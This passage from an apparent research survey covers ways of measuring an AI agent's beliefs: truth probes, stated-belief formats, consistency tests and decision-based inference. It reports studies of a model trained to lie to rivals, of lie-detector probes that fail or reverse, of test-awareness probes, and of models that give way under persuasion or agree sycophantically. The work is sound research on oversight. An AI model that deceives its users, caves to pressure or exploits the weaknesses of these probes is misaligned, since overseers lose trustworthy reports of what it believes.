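This is the best support so far for the idea that probes find something belief-like. Moderate coherence is still a real shortfall, because coherence is the only criterion researchers can check without knowing the answers. The uniformity result also has two possible explanations. A model might have one representation of truth that a narrow training set fails to isolate, or it might have several, and a broad training set might find a compromise direction that works tolerably well for all of them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already warned that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may fit their spurious features. Training on more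 than 40 datasets improved its probe's performance on new tasks.

Some of Poulis and colleagues' results favour the second reading, at least for harder claims. They tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether those statements were true, but not along the direction the two-city probe had learned. An uncertain probe output on a complicated claim may therefore mean that the probe doesn't suit the claim rather than that the agent has doubts. Many of the things an agent has to get right, such as whether a repair to its code fixed every failing test, are more like the five-city statements than like "Paris is in France".

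Meeting the criteria would not eliminate the rival properties either, since a representation of what people commonly believe could satisfy all four.

### When two labels are the same label

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly a coinciding property can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. The model should report the flag truthfully when an ally asks and falsely when a rival asks. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the flag from ally trials only. On those trials, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always identical, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and therefore

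AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Reward training taught a Gemma 2 model to lie to rivals every time. On this model, the probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair of trials backwards. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had hidden or lost it.

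The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole gain. The prompt also states the value of the flag, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu claims that the information is still there, but makes no claim about what the model believes. The overlap also doesn't determine which property a probe will pick up. For two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

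Ordinary truth probes have much the same weakness. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so for most training statements, whether the statement is true coincides with whether the model is supposed to say it. Forty turns of pressure from another party could change what the agent is supposed to say without changing what it believes about lightning.

### Readings that depend on context

A good measure of belief should respond to context. An agent that reads two reports of the same tower being hit should become more confident that lightning can strike twice. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to context for the right reasons. They placed a premise before a conclusion, for example "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet", and compared the probe's reading with and without the premise.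 As controls, they replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters.

One logistic probe, tested on a Llama 2 model with school science questions, gave an average probability of 0.50 when there was no premise. A supporting premise raised this to 0.78 and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24, as expected. But unrelated premises moved the readings 0.90 times as far as relevant ones, and random characters moved them 1.04 times as far. These ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52 for a probe whose training examples included premises, so a probe for an agent should at least be trained on examples with some context. Even then, about half of a typical shift in the reading could come from text that had no bearing on the question.

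Schouten and colleagues also found signs that the model uses the direction in its reasoning. When they pushed the activations for a premise towards "false", the probe's readings for conclusions that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. They also found that the later layers of an OLMo model trained to follow instructions were more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise than those of a version without that training. This suggests that such training makes models more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. An agent's context contains many earlier assertions, and in the lightning experiment half of them come from the party who disputes the claim.

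Longer text is also harder to probe. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer from activations partway through its written reasoning. Linear probes that read a single token performed near chance at every layer and position, while attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded. A probe that reads only one token may therefore miss an agent's conclusion even though the activations contain it.

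Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating factual from non-factual answers can reverse its classifications during a conversation. In a simple case, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model starts giving reversed answers. Within three turns, the factuality direction they had found in an empty context classified false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. They suspected that this direction tracked which answer was called for, so they trained a new one to identify factual answers to both normal and opposite-day questions. The new direction still reversed on questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that subject, and on questions about chakras after a conversation in which the model claimed spiritual powers.

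Several details suggest that the model was adopting a role. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the probe readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently taken a position itself. The shifts were similar whether Gemma had produced its side of the conversation or the researchers had replayed a script. They were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion-parameter version, and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so they may not fade as models improve. Steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

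The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can affect its result as much as what the agent has read. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually find the probe's direction by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task identical. Two directions built from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four sizes of one model, the choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed more aware of testing (a correlation of 0.94 with size) or less (−0.82).

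Noël then found that 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. Testing on unlimited items would raise the reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.018 to only 0.021, whereas using unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

These figures concern awareness of testing and may not apply to truth probes. Truth probes can work in a format they weren't trained on. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain text and tested them on statements in a chat, with AUROCs of 0.92 for a Llama model and 0.99 for a Qwen model. But the mass-mean truth probe is also a difference between two averages, and few researchers report how their results vary with the wording.

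### An instrument that moves with the agent

Context dependence is a more serious problem for agents than for models that answer one question at a time, because an agent's context keeps growing and the intervention in a belief-change experiment becomes part of it. Suppose that before a dispute about lightning, true statements about lightning have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). Afterwards, the true ones are at (−1, 3) and the false ones at (1, −3). The original probe, with the direction (2, 0), now scores the true statements −2 and the false ones 2, the reverse of its earlier scores. The agent may have changed its beliefs about lightning, or it may still separate the same true and false statements, but along a different direction.

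Training a new probe after the dispute doesn't show what the agent now believes. If the researcher trains it on correctly labelled statements about lightning, it will learn whatever direction now separates the true ones from the false ones, and its scores will suggest that the agent believes the truth even if the agent has been thoroughly persuaded of the opposite. Retraining can also create large apparent differences that aren't real. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different sets of instructions for the flag game. Probes retrained for each set had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, trained once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials.

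Keeping the old probe and checking it on unrelated facts is safer, but the probe in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would have passed that check. Stable readings for basic science show only that the truth direction hasn't turned for everything, and it may still have turned for lightning. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a more informative method, comparing the angle and length of each statement's truth vector with and without added context. A large change in angle would be a reason not to trust the old probe, although it still wouldn't show what the agent believes.

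### Which rival properties researchers have ruled out

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, make the broadest comparison of rival probes. They define a model's default belief as the position it states consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether probes could still recover the default belief.

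At first, most of the eight existing probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, some probes fell below chance.

To find out why, they built three tests in which truth and a rival property favour different answers. In the likelihood test, examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable. In the test of a character's belief, the model plays someone like Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which follows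 it. The table gives AUROCs for four of the existing probes and a new one they designed.

| What the probe was trained on | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements, in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
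| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the rival explanations for what a truth probe detects, likelihood has the strongest evidence against it. Probes trained on plain and negated statements ranked the true answer higher even when it was less probable, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding. But this result doesn't hold for probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest.

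Compliance is a much more serious rival explanation. Seven of the eight existing probes scored below 0.4 on that test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The new probe differs from the one in the first row mainly because its training data also include questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate these properties. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, since those characters were not in its training data. But Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy, the opposite-day questions, on one of the same models, Gemma 3 27B, and their direction still reversed in long conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges. There are probably other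 rival explanations too, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 with the character prompts.

Researchers have only partly ruled out that truth probes detect other people's beliefs instead of the model's. Several probes ignored the belief of *Nora*, a character the model is playing. In the lightning experiment, a probe is more likely to be picking up the other party's belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) shows that models represent what others believe. In short stories where a character may be mistaken, linear probes on certain attention heads could identify the character's belief with over 80% accuracy. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used control tasks to confirm that such representations are not just a by-product of chance correlations,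 but found that small changes to the prompt disrupted them.

The evidence on whether a truth probe tracks plausibility is indirect. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate claims that people in a historical figure's era accepted, which are mostly plausible falsehoods, from claims those people considered false. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of their truth probe, so the two probes measure different things. They still caution that their truth probe may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

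Nobody has ruled out that truth probes detect expert consensus rather than truth. It is hard to see how labelled statements could settle this, because researchers take the labels from settled knowledge, which is what experts agree on. To separate truth from consensus, they would need statements on which the experts are wrong and the researchers know better.

A probe meant to measure belief could track truth instead. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so in their data the model's default belief always matches the truth, and their new probe could be tracking either one. Telling the two apart would require statements that a model consistently gets wrong in neutral conditions.

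## Asking the agent: stated beliefs and consistency tests

A researcher who has no access to an agent's activations, or doesn't trust her probe, can ask the agent what it believes. This works on any model and needs no training data, but the answer depends on how she words the question, and the agent may give that answer for reasons other than belief.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest format is a forced choice, such as "Can lightning strike the same place twice? Answer yes or no." It requires a yes or no even from an agent that leans neither way, and it doesn't record how confident the agent is. An agent whose credence fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would seem to have changed its mind, while one whose credence fell from 0.99 to 0.51 would not.

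A rating scale, for example from 0 to 100, would register the larger fall, but the ratings are comparable only if the agent uses the numbers the same way each time. The choice between these formats can alter a study's conclusions. Geng and colleagues used both to compare ways for one model to persuade another. GPT-5 changed its forced choice most often when the other model offered information (72.7% of cases), but its ratings moved furthest when the other model appealed to values (35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information). With DeepSeek V3.1, a two-sided debate changed the most choices but moved the ratings less than four of the five one-sided techniques did.

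The researcher can also ask for a probability, which assumes that the agent can put its uncertainty into a number. Smolin and Wilder tested this assumption on 500 cases in each of three subjects, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They asked a model 16 differently worded questions about each case and inferred a credence from the answers. With the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a credence inferred from all the remaining answers did. With weak models, it predicted them much less well. This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability summarises how it will respond to other questions about the same case, although the study covered only one-off decisions rather than answers given over a conversation.

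With the fourth format, the researcher looks at the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token, instead of only the word it produces. This turns a forced choice into a graded score, but it assumes that uncertainty about the next word reflects uncertainty about the claim. A model may also tend to answer "True" to everything. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) corrects for this by comparing a claim E with its negation:

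belief score = [p("True" | E) − p("True" | not E)] / [p("True" | E) + p("True" | not E)]

If the agent gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for "lightning can strike the same place twice" and 0.3 for the denial, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. If it gives 0.9 to both, the score is 0. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 also produce 0.5, even though the agent would then rarely answer "True" to either statement. The researcher should therefore report the original probabilities too.

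In any of these formats, the question and its answer can influence later turns if they stay in the agent's context. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, avoided this by asking a separate yes-or-no question after each turn and leaving it out of the main conversation. They argue that this captures real belief changes better than the model's conversational replies, which may reject an argument even as its yes-or-no answer changes. However, the yes-or-no answer is still only a stated belief.

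### Six consistency tests on one claim

The table applies six consistency tests to the claim that lightning can strike the same place twice. All the answers are invented.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the agent answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks for the probability that a place lightning has hit can be hit again | 0.80 to the original question, 0.70 to the new one | Gap of 0.10 |
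| Negation | Asks for the probability that lightning cannot strike the same place twice | 0.80 for the claim, 0.40 for its denial | Sum is 0.20 too high |
| Implication | Asks about ten towers that lightning hit last year | Says that seven are still at risk | 0.70 consistent |
| Probability rules | Asks how likely it is that lightning will hit the mast this year, and how likely it is that this will happen and the claim is true | 0.10 for the first, 0.15 for both together | 0.05 above the maximum |
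| Repeated challenge | Disputes the claim four times in each of ten conversations | Still affirms it at the end of six | 0.60 kept |
| Stability over turns | Asks the same question after each of 40 turns of unrelated work | Changes its answer four times | Drift rate of 0.10 |

A simple gap treats all differences of the same size as equally serious. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instead calculates how much a trader could gain, whatever the truth turned out to be, by correcting the two answers. Let a be the probability the agent gives the claim, and b the probability implied by its other answer. In a rewording test, b is that answer itself, and in a negation test it is 1 minus that answer. With logarithmic scoring, the gain works out as

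violation = −2 ln[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

In the negation example, a is 0.80 and b is 0.60. The trader would move both to 0.71 and gain 0.049. If a were 0.99 and b were 0.79, the gap would still be 0.20, but the gain would be 0.145, because the agent would be giving the statement a 1% chance of being false in one answer and a 21% chance in the other.

An implication test is fair only if the agent accepts that the claim implies the consequence, so *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counted only cases where the model accepted both A and "if A, then B", and then checked whether it accepted B. Sturgeon and colleagues used open questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier claim or is only stating it. A judge model labelled each reply as consistent with believing the claim, inconsistent, hedged or incoherent. An agent can't pass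 this test by repeating its claim, but it can pass by reasoning well from a claim it doesn't believe.

Under the rules of probability, the order of the evidence also shouldn't affect an agent's final credence, provided the order carries no information. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this by placing one compelling item at four different positions in an otherwise identical list of ten. The score is the model's stated belief when the item comes first, minus its average stated belief when the item comes later. One model had a pronounced order bias even though its probabilities were well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency. In the lightning experiment, an agent might therefore reach a different view depending on whether the best argument came at turn 3 or turn 38.

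### Keeping to an undisclosed choice

An agent has the most trouble staying consistent across turns when it hasn't written down what it is supposed to remember. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a guessing game. The researchers gave a model ten numbers, or ten named things such as animals, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a separate branch of the conversation, which item it had chosen. The drift rate is the number of times this answer changed, divided by the number of turns.

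| Model, without extended reasoning | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Each of these models changed its answer at least once in 95% or more of its games. Luo and colleagues removed the usual randomness from how the models picked tokens, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the changes. GPT-4o changed its target in every game, but a judge model found no contradictions in its yes-or-no answers, so someone reading only the main conversation would have thought it was consistent.

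These models are all more than a year old, and the result is weak evidence about beliefs in general. A model may never have chosen a number, but given answers that fitted several and named one only when asked. The models did keep to a target when the context stated it. A well-known fact about lightning also differs from an arbitrary choice, because training makes the agent more likely to return to the same answer. The finding is more relevant to conclusions an agent reaches during a task. If an agent decides that one of ten components is faulty but doesn't write this down, its later answers may not reflect that decision.

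Factual questions raise a different problem, because a model's answer may change when it solves the question better or worse. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, then testing whether the model's belief stays consistent as a logical conversation continues. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped. That training also increased logical failures, so an agent may hold a view more consistently while reasoning from it less well.

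### Holding a view under pressure

Repeated challenges most resemble the lightning dispute, and researchers also use them to test claims they have implanted by training. Huang and colleagues sent six models up to four messages arguing for a wrong answer. Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model began with the right answer and had switched to the wrong one by the fourth message. With no special persuasion strategy, GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7 and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, averaged 3.5. Larger models were not always more robust, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3 and the 72-billion-parameter version 32.5. The score is flawed because it counts a question the model gets wrong from the start as robust.

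Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose claims that ought to be much harder to shake. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on. They tested whether models would keep affirming that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The other party in the conversation appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, and used the model's concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the claims.

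All eight models tested in October 2025 abandoned their claims when challenged, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship, but they too abandoned their claims when asked whether they could know anything. The models kept a claim only as long as they could answer the latest argument against it. No model kept its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

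The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run, either by affirming the false claim or by openly suspending judgement. A model with an independent 2% chance of giving way at each of 20 turns would have an 87% chance of failing at least once in five runs. They had also adjusted their prompts to find ones that made models give way.

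It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs. Some of the challenges demanded that the model state the false claim without caveats, so a model could comply without being persuaded. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model might go along with the user without saying so. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described horizons, ships and a sun circling overhead to match. This description would pass an implication test, but a model could write the same thing while only supposing that the Earth was flat. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The later version claims only that the tested beliefs didn't get the protection expected of core beliefs, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

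### A scale with reversed items

A single rating can't distinguish agreement with a claim from a habit of agreeing. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues address this by including items worded in opposite directions. Their agents rated six statements about subsidies for electric vehicles from 1 to 7, three in favour and three against. If all items have equal weight, the score is

x = Σ sₖ(qₖ − 4) / 18

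where qₖ is the rating of item k, and sₖ is 1 for items in favour and −1 for items against. The result runs from −1 to 1.

To test a belief about lightning, a researcher could write three statements that affirm the claim and three that deny it. An agent that rates the affirming statements 6, 6 and 5 and the denying ones 2, 3 and 2 scores 10/18, or 0.56. An agent that rates every statement 7 scores 0. This keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for conviction, but it could still be mistaken for neutrality, so the researcher should also check for identical ratings. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found identical ratings in only 1% to 1.5% of surveys. Ratings were also highly consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum).

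Their most useful addition is a control in which agents took the survey for 20 rounds with no discussion. In one set of runs, ten agents started with views whose standard deviation was 0.47. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 5, this fell to 0.14 with no discussion and to 0.16 when they heard one another's arguments. Without the control, a researcher would probably conclude that the agents had persuaded one another. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1, the standard deviation rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

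Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also gave agents strongly committed personas. Without discussion, those running on Claude Opus 5 moved by an average of 0.26, but all stayed on their original side. With discussion, they moved by 0.51, and only 60% stayed on that side. The control agents neither heard other agents nor wrote statements of their own, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hearing arguments from that of making them. But because agents moved about half as far without discussion as with it, the lightning experiment needs a control group that answers the same questions over forty turns without a dispute.

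### What a numeric self-report measures

Repeated questions can also affect what they are supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with linear probes for those states. They did not study factual beliefs. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn, they asked the model in a side branch for a rating from 0 to 9 (for example, of how happy it was) and took probe readings before and after the question.

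The ratings barely tracked the states that the probes had detected beforehand. Even where the relationship was significant and positive, the earlier probe reading explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. A reading taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in the ordinary next turn. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same amount, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

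The ratings were not specific either. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The models' ratings of themselves were related nearly as strongly to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Yet steering activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. These internal states therefore seem to affect the ratings, but a rating is a poor measure of any one state before the question is asked.

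The closer match after the question may be partly artificial, because that probe reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating. Martorell and Bianchi also tested compressed versions of the models and used only one wording for each state. Their results may not carry over to factual beliefs, which are much more useful for a model to represent accurately. Smolin and Wilder's result is more encouraging, but they compared stated probabilities with other outputs, while Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings with activations from before the question. A stated probability could predict an agent's other answers well and still differ from what a probe would have found just before the question. To compare stated probabilities with probe readings, a researcher should record the activations before asking the agent anything.

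Huang and colleagues found that asking for a rating can also affect a model's answers about facts. When models had to state their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, their average robustness to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by an average of 18.7 points, while Mistral 7B became much more robust on factual questions. A researcher who adds a confidence question halfway through a study therefore can't treat the later answers as comparable with the earlier ones.

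### Inconsistent answers from a stable belief

An agent can hold a stable belief and still give contradictory answers. Suppose its credence that lightning can strike the same place twice stays at 0.5. If one wording leads it to answer "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.3, and another only when it is above 0.6, it will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to act on a possibility when the prompt described the action as a bet. A single inferred credence still helped to explain these models' answers across wordings. The effects of wording were largely absent from the strongest model they examined, so wording is a less convincing explanation when a highly capable agent answers inconsistently.

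Reasoning adds another source of variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the researcher asks an agent only once before the dispute and once after it, a change in its answer may come from differences in reasoning that would have occurred without the dispute. She should have the agent reason from scratch several times both before and after.

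Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that a model should revise its beliefs in response to some new information, but not all. A test that rewards only unchanged answers would mark a justified revision as a failure, so the researcher needs to decide beforehand which messages contain real evidence.

### Consistent answers without a belief

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) changed the text around a question without changing the question's content, using 26 models and six benchmarks. Answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. This suggests that stable answers often draw on knowledge, but an agent can also consistently repeat a common falsehood.

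An agent may answer consistently only because it can see its earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025), which presents a framework for testing models' personalities, found that keeping more question-and-answer pairs in GPT-3.5's context made its responses more consistent, because the pairs acted as examples to imitate. Researchers can avoid this by asking each reworded question in a separate copy of the conversation.

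Developers can also train consistency directly, but this can improve one kind of consistency and leave another almost unchanged. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to give the same distribution of answers to a question whatever context comes before it. Luo and colleagues used a related method on a Qwen model and cut its drift rate from 37% to 14%, but the judge model still found contradictions in all of its games. When they instead trained it on the answers to the side questions, contradictions fell to 14% of games, but the drift rate fell only to 32%.

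An instruction alone can make a model much harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's robustness at 60.1, averaged over all their persuasion strategies. It rose to 95.0 when they told the model to keep correct answers even against persuasive arguments, and to 98.6 when they instead trained it on examples of resisting persuasion. The instruction gave the model no new facts about the questions, so the robustness score depends heavily on how the model treats challenges, as well as on what it takes to be true.

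An agent's tendency to agree with the user can make its beliefs look less stable or more stable than they are. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that found sycophancy, a shift towards the user's position whether or not it is correct, in 58.19% of cases. Such an agent may deny the claim about lightning when the user disputes it, without being persuaded. It may also affirm the claim in every rewording because the user endorsed it at the start, and so seem to believe it firmly.

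To test whether the agent is only agreeing with the other party, the researcher can vary that party's view. In one version of the lightning experiment, the other party disputes the claim, and in another it defends the claim just as persistently. She can also separate the question from the person the agent might want to please. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tells a model that "someone" chose a particular answer, without saying that the answer was the model's own, and then asks it to trust its own knowledge. After the dispute, a new user with no stated opinion could ask about lightning while the agent can still see the transcript. If the agent affirms the claim to the new user after denying it to the person who disputed it, it was probably agreeing with the disputant rather than changing its mind.

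## Inferring beliefs from the agent's decisions

If a user disputes an agent's claim that a building is at risk from lightning, the agent may deny the claim to please the user but still order a lightning rod. Its decisions can therefore show whether a changed answer affects anything beyond the conversation. But a decision depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes, so a researcher who observes only decisions has to infer both.

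### Solving for belief and desire together

Suppose the agent has to decide whether to protect the repaired mast. Ordering a rod that turns out to be unnecessary wastes c₁, and leaving the mast unprotected costs c₂ if lightning hits it again. An agent that minimises its expected cost orders the rod whenever its credence in another strike is at least

p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If c₂ is ten times c₁, this threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If c₂ is only twice c₁, it is 1/3. An agent that orders the rod in the first case but not in the second therefore acts as if its credence were between 0.09 and 0.33. The inference fails if the agent doesn't weigh the costs as described. An agent that cared more about the budget than its instructions specified could make the same two choices with a higher credence.

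In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to find both unknowns from choices alone. Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey thought of a degree of belief as a cause of action. Ramsey compared it to a length of time, and thought that neither has an exact meaning until someone specifies how to measure it.

His method starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as whether a coin will land heads. Offer someone two bets. One pays a holiday for heads and a book for tails, and the other pays the reverse. If the person prefers holidays to books but doesn't mind which bet they get, then

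P · u(holiday) + (1 − P) · u(book) = P · u(book) + (1 − P) · u(holiday)

where P is their credence in heads and u is the value they place on each prize. Rearranging gives (2P − 1)(u(holiday) − u(book)) = 0. The prizes differ in value, so P must be ½, which is the first step in the derivation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*.

The coin can now measure desires. If the person likes a prize exactly as much as an even chance of the holiday or the book, its value is halfway between theirs. Repeating this step produces a whole scale, which can then measure other beliefs. Suppose the holiday is worth 1 and the book 0. If the person likes a guaranteed prize worth 0.25 exactly as much as "the holiday if lightning hits the mast, otherwise the book", their credence in a strike is 0.25.

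In 1954, Leonard Savage proved more generally that if someone's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of consistency, there is exactly one set of probabilities on which that person maximises expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Those probabilities may not be the person's beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that we can't use such theorems to establish what degrees of belief are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms while having little to do with their actual beliefs, but adds that belief still seems the best explanation of such orderly preferences. That reply is weaker for a trained agent than for a person, because an agent that learned to follow a building code might make perfectly consistent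 choices about masts without having any view about lightning. An interpretationist can accept this and still attribute the belief if it predicts the agent's other behaviour.

### Agents that can't collect their winnings

Economists make people's reports of their beliefs more trustworthy by paying for accuracy. One scheme, based on the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the probability the person reports. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports 0.7 expects to earn 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79. Exaggerating to 1 lowers this to $0.70, and any other report besides 0.7 also lowers it.

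Herrmann and Levinstein object to these payments, as they do to bets, because a language model can't collect them and might not care about money if it could. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem with a fictional currency, LLMCoin. The researchers did very little to convince the models that LLMCoin mattered, and acknowledge that this may have weakened any effect of the incentive.

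### A test that assumes no particular utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid the problem by not assuming any particular preferences for the model. They ask the model for a probability in one context and a decision about the same case in another, so neither answer can influence the other. They then test whether a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions.

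"Nearly rational" has a precise meaning here. The agent sets the chance qₐ of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ qₐ · EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, given the agent's credence, and C is a penalty that makes some randomness worthwhile. With a common choice of C, an agent choosing between two equally good actions takes each half the time, and it takes the better one 88% of the time if its expected utility is higher by 2. The definition also covers agents that stay close to a default policy learned in training. It implies two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

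**Sufficiency** means that the decision adds no information about the truth once the researcher knows the stated probability. Take 200 patients whom an agent rates as 50% likely to be ill. It treats 100 of them, of whom 70 turn out to be ill, and leaves 100 untreated, of whom 30 are ill. A forecaster who knows only the stated probability has to predict 50% for everyone, for an average squared error of 0.25. One who also knows the decisions can predict 70% for the treated patients and 30% for the others, which lowers the error to

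0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

This is a reduction of 16%. If the decisions carried no information, the illness rates of the two groups would rarely differ by more than about 14 percentage points, but they differ by 40. The agent's decisions reflect information about these patients that its stated probability leaves out.

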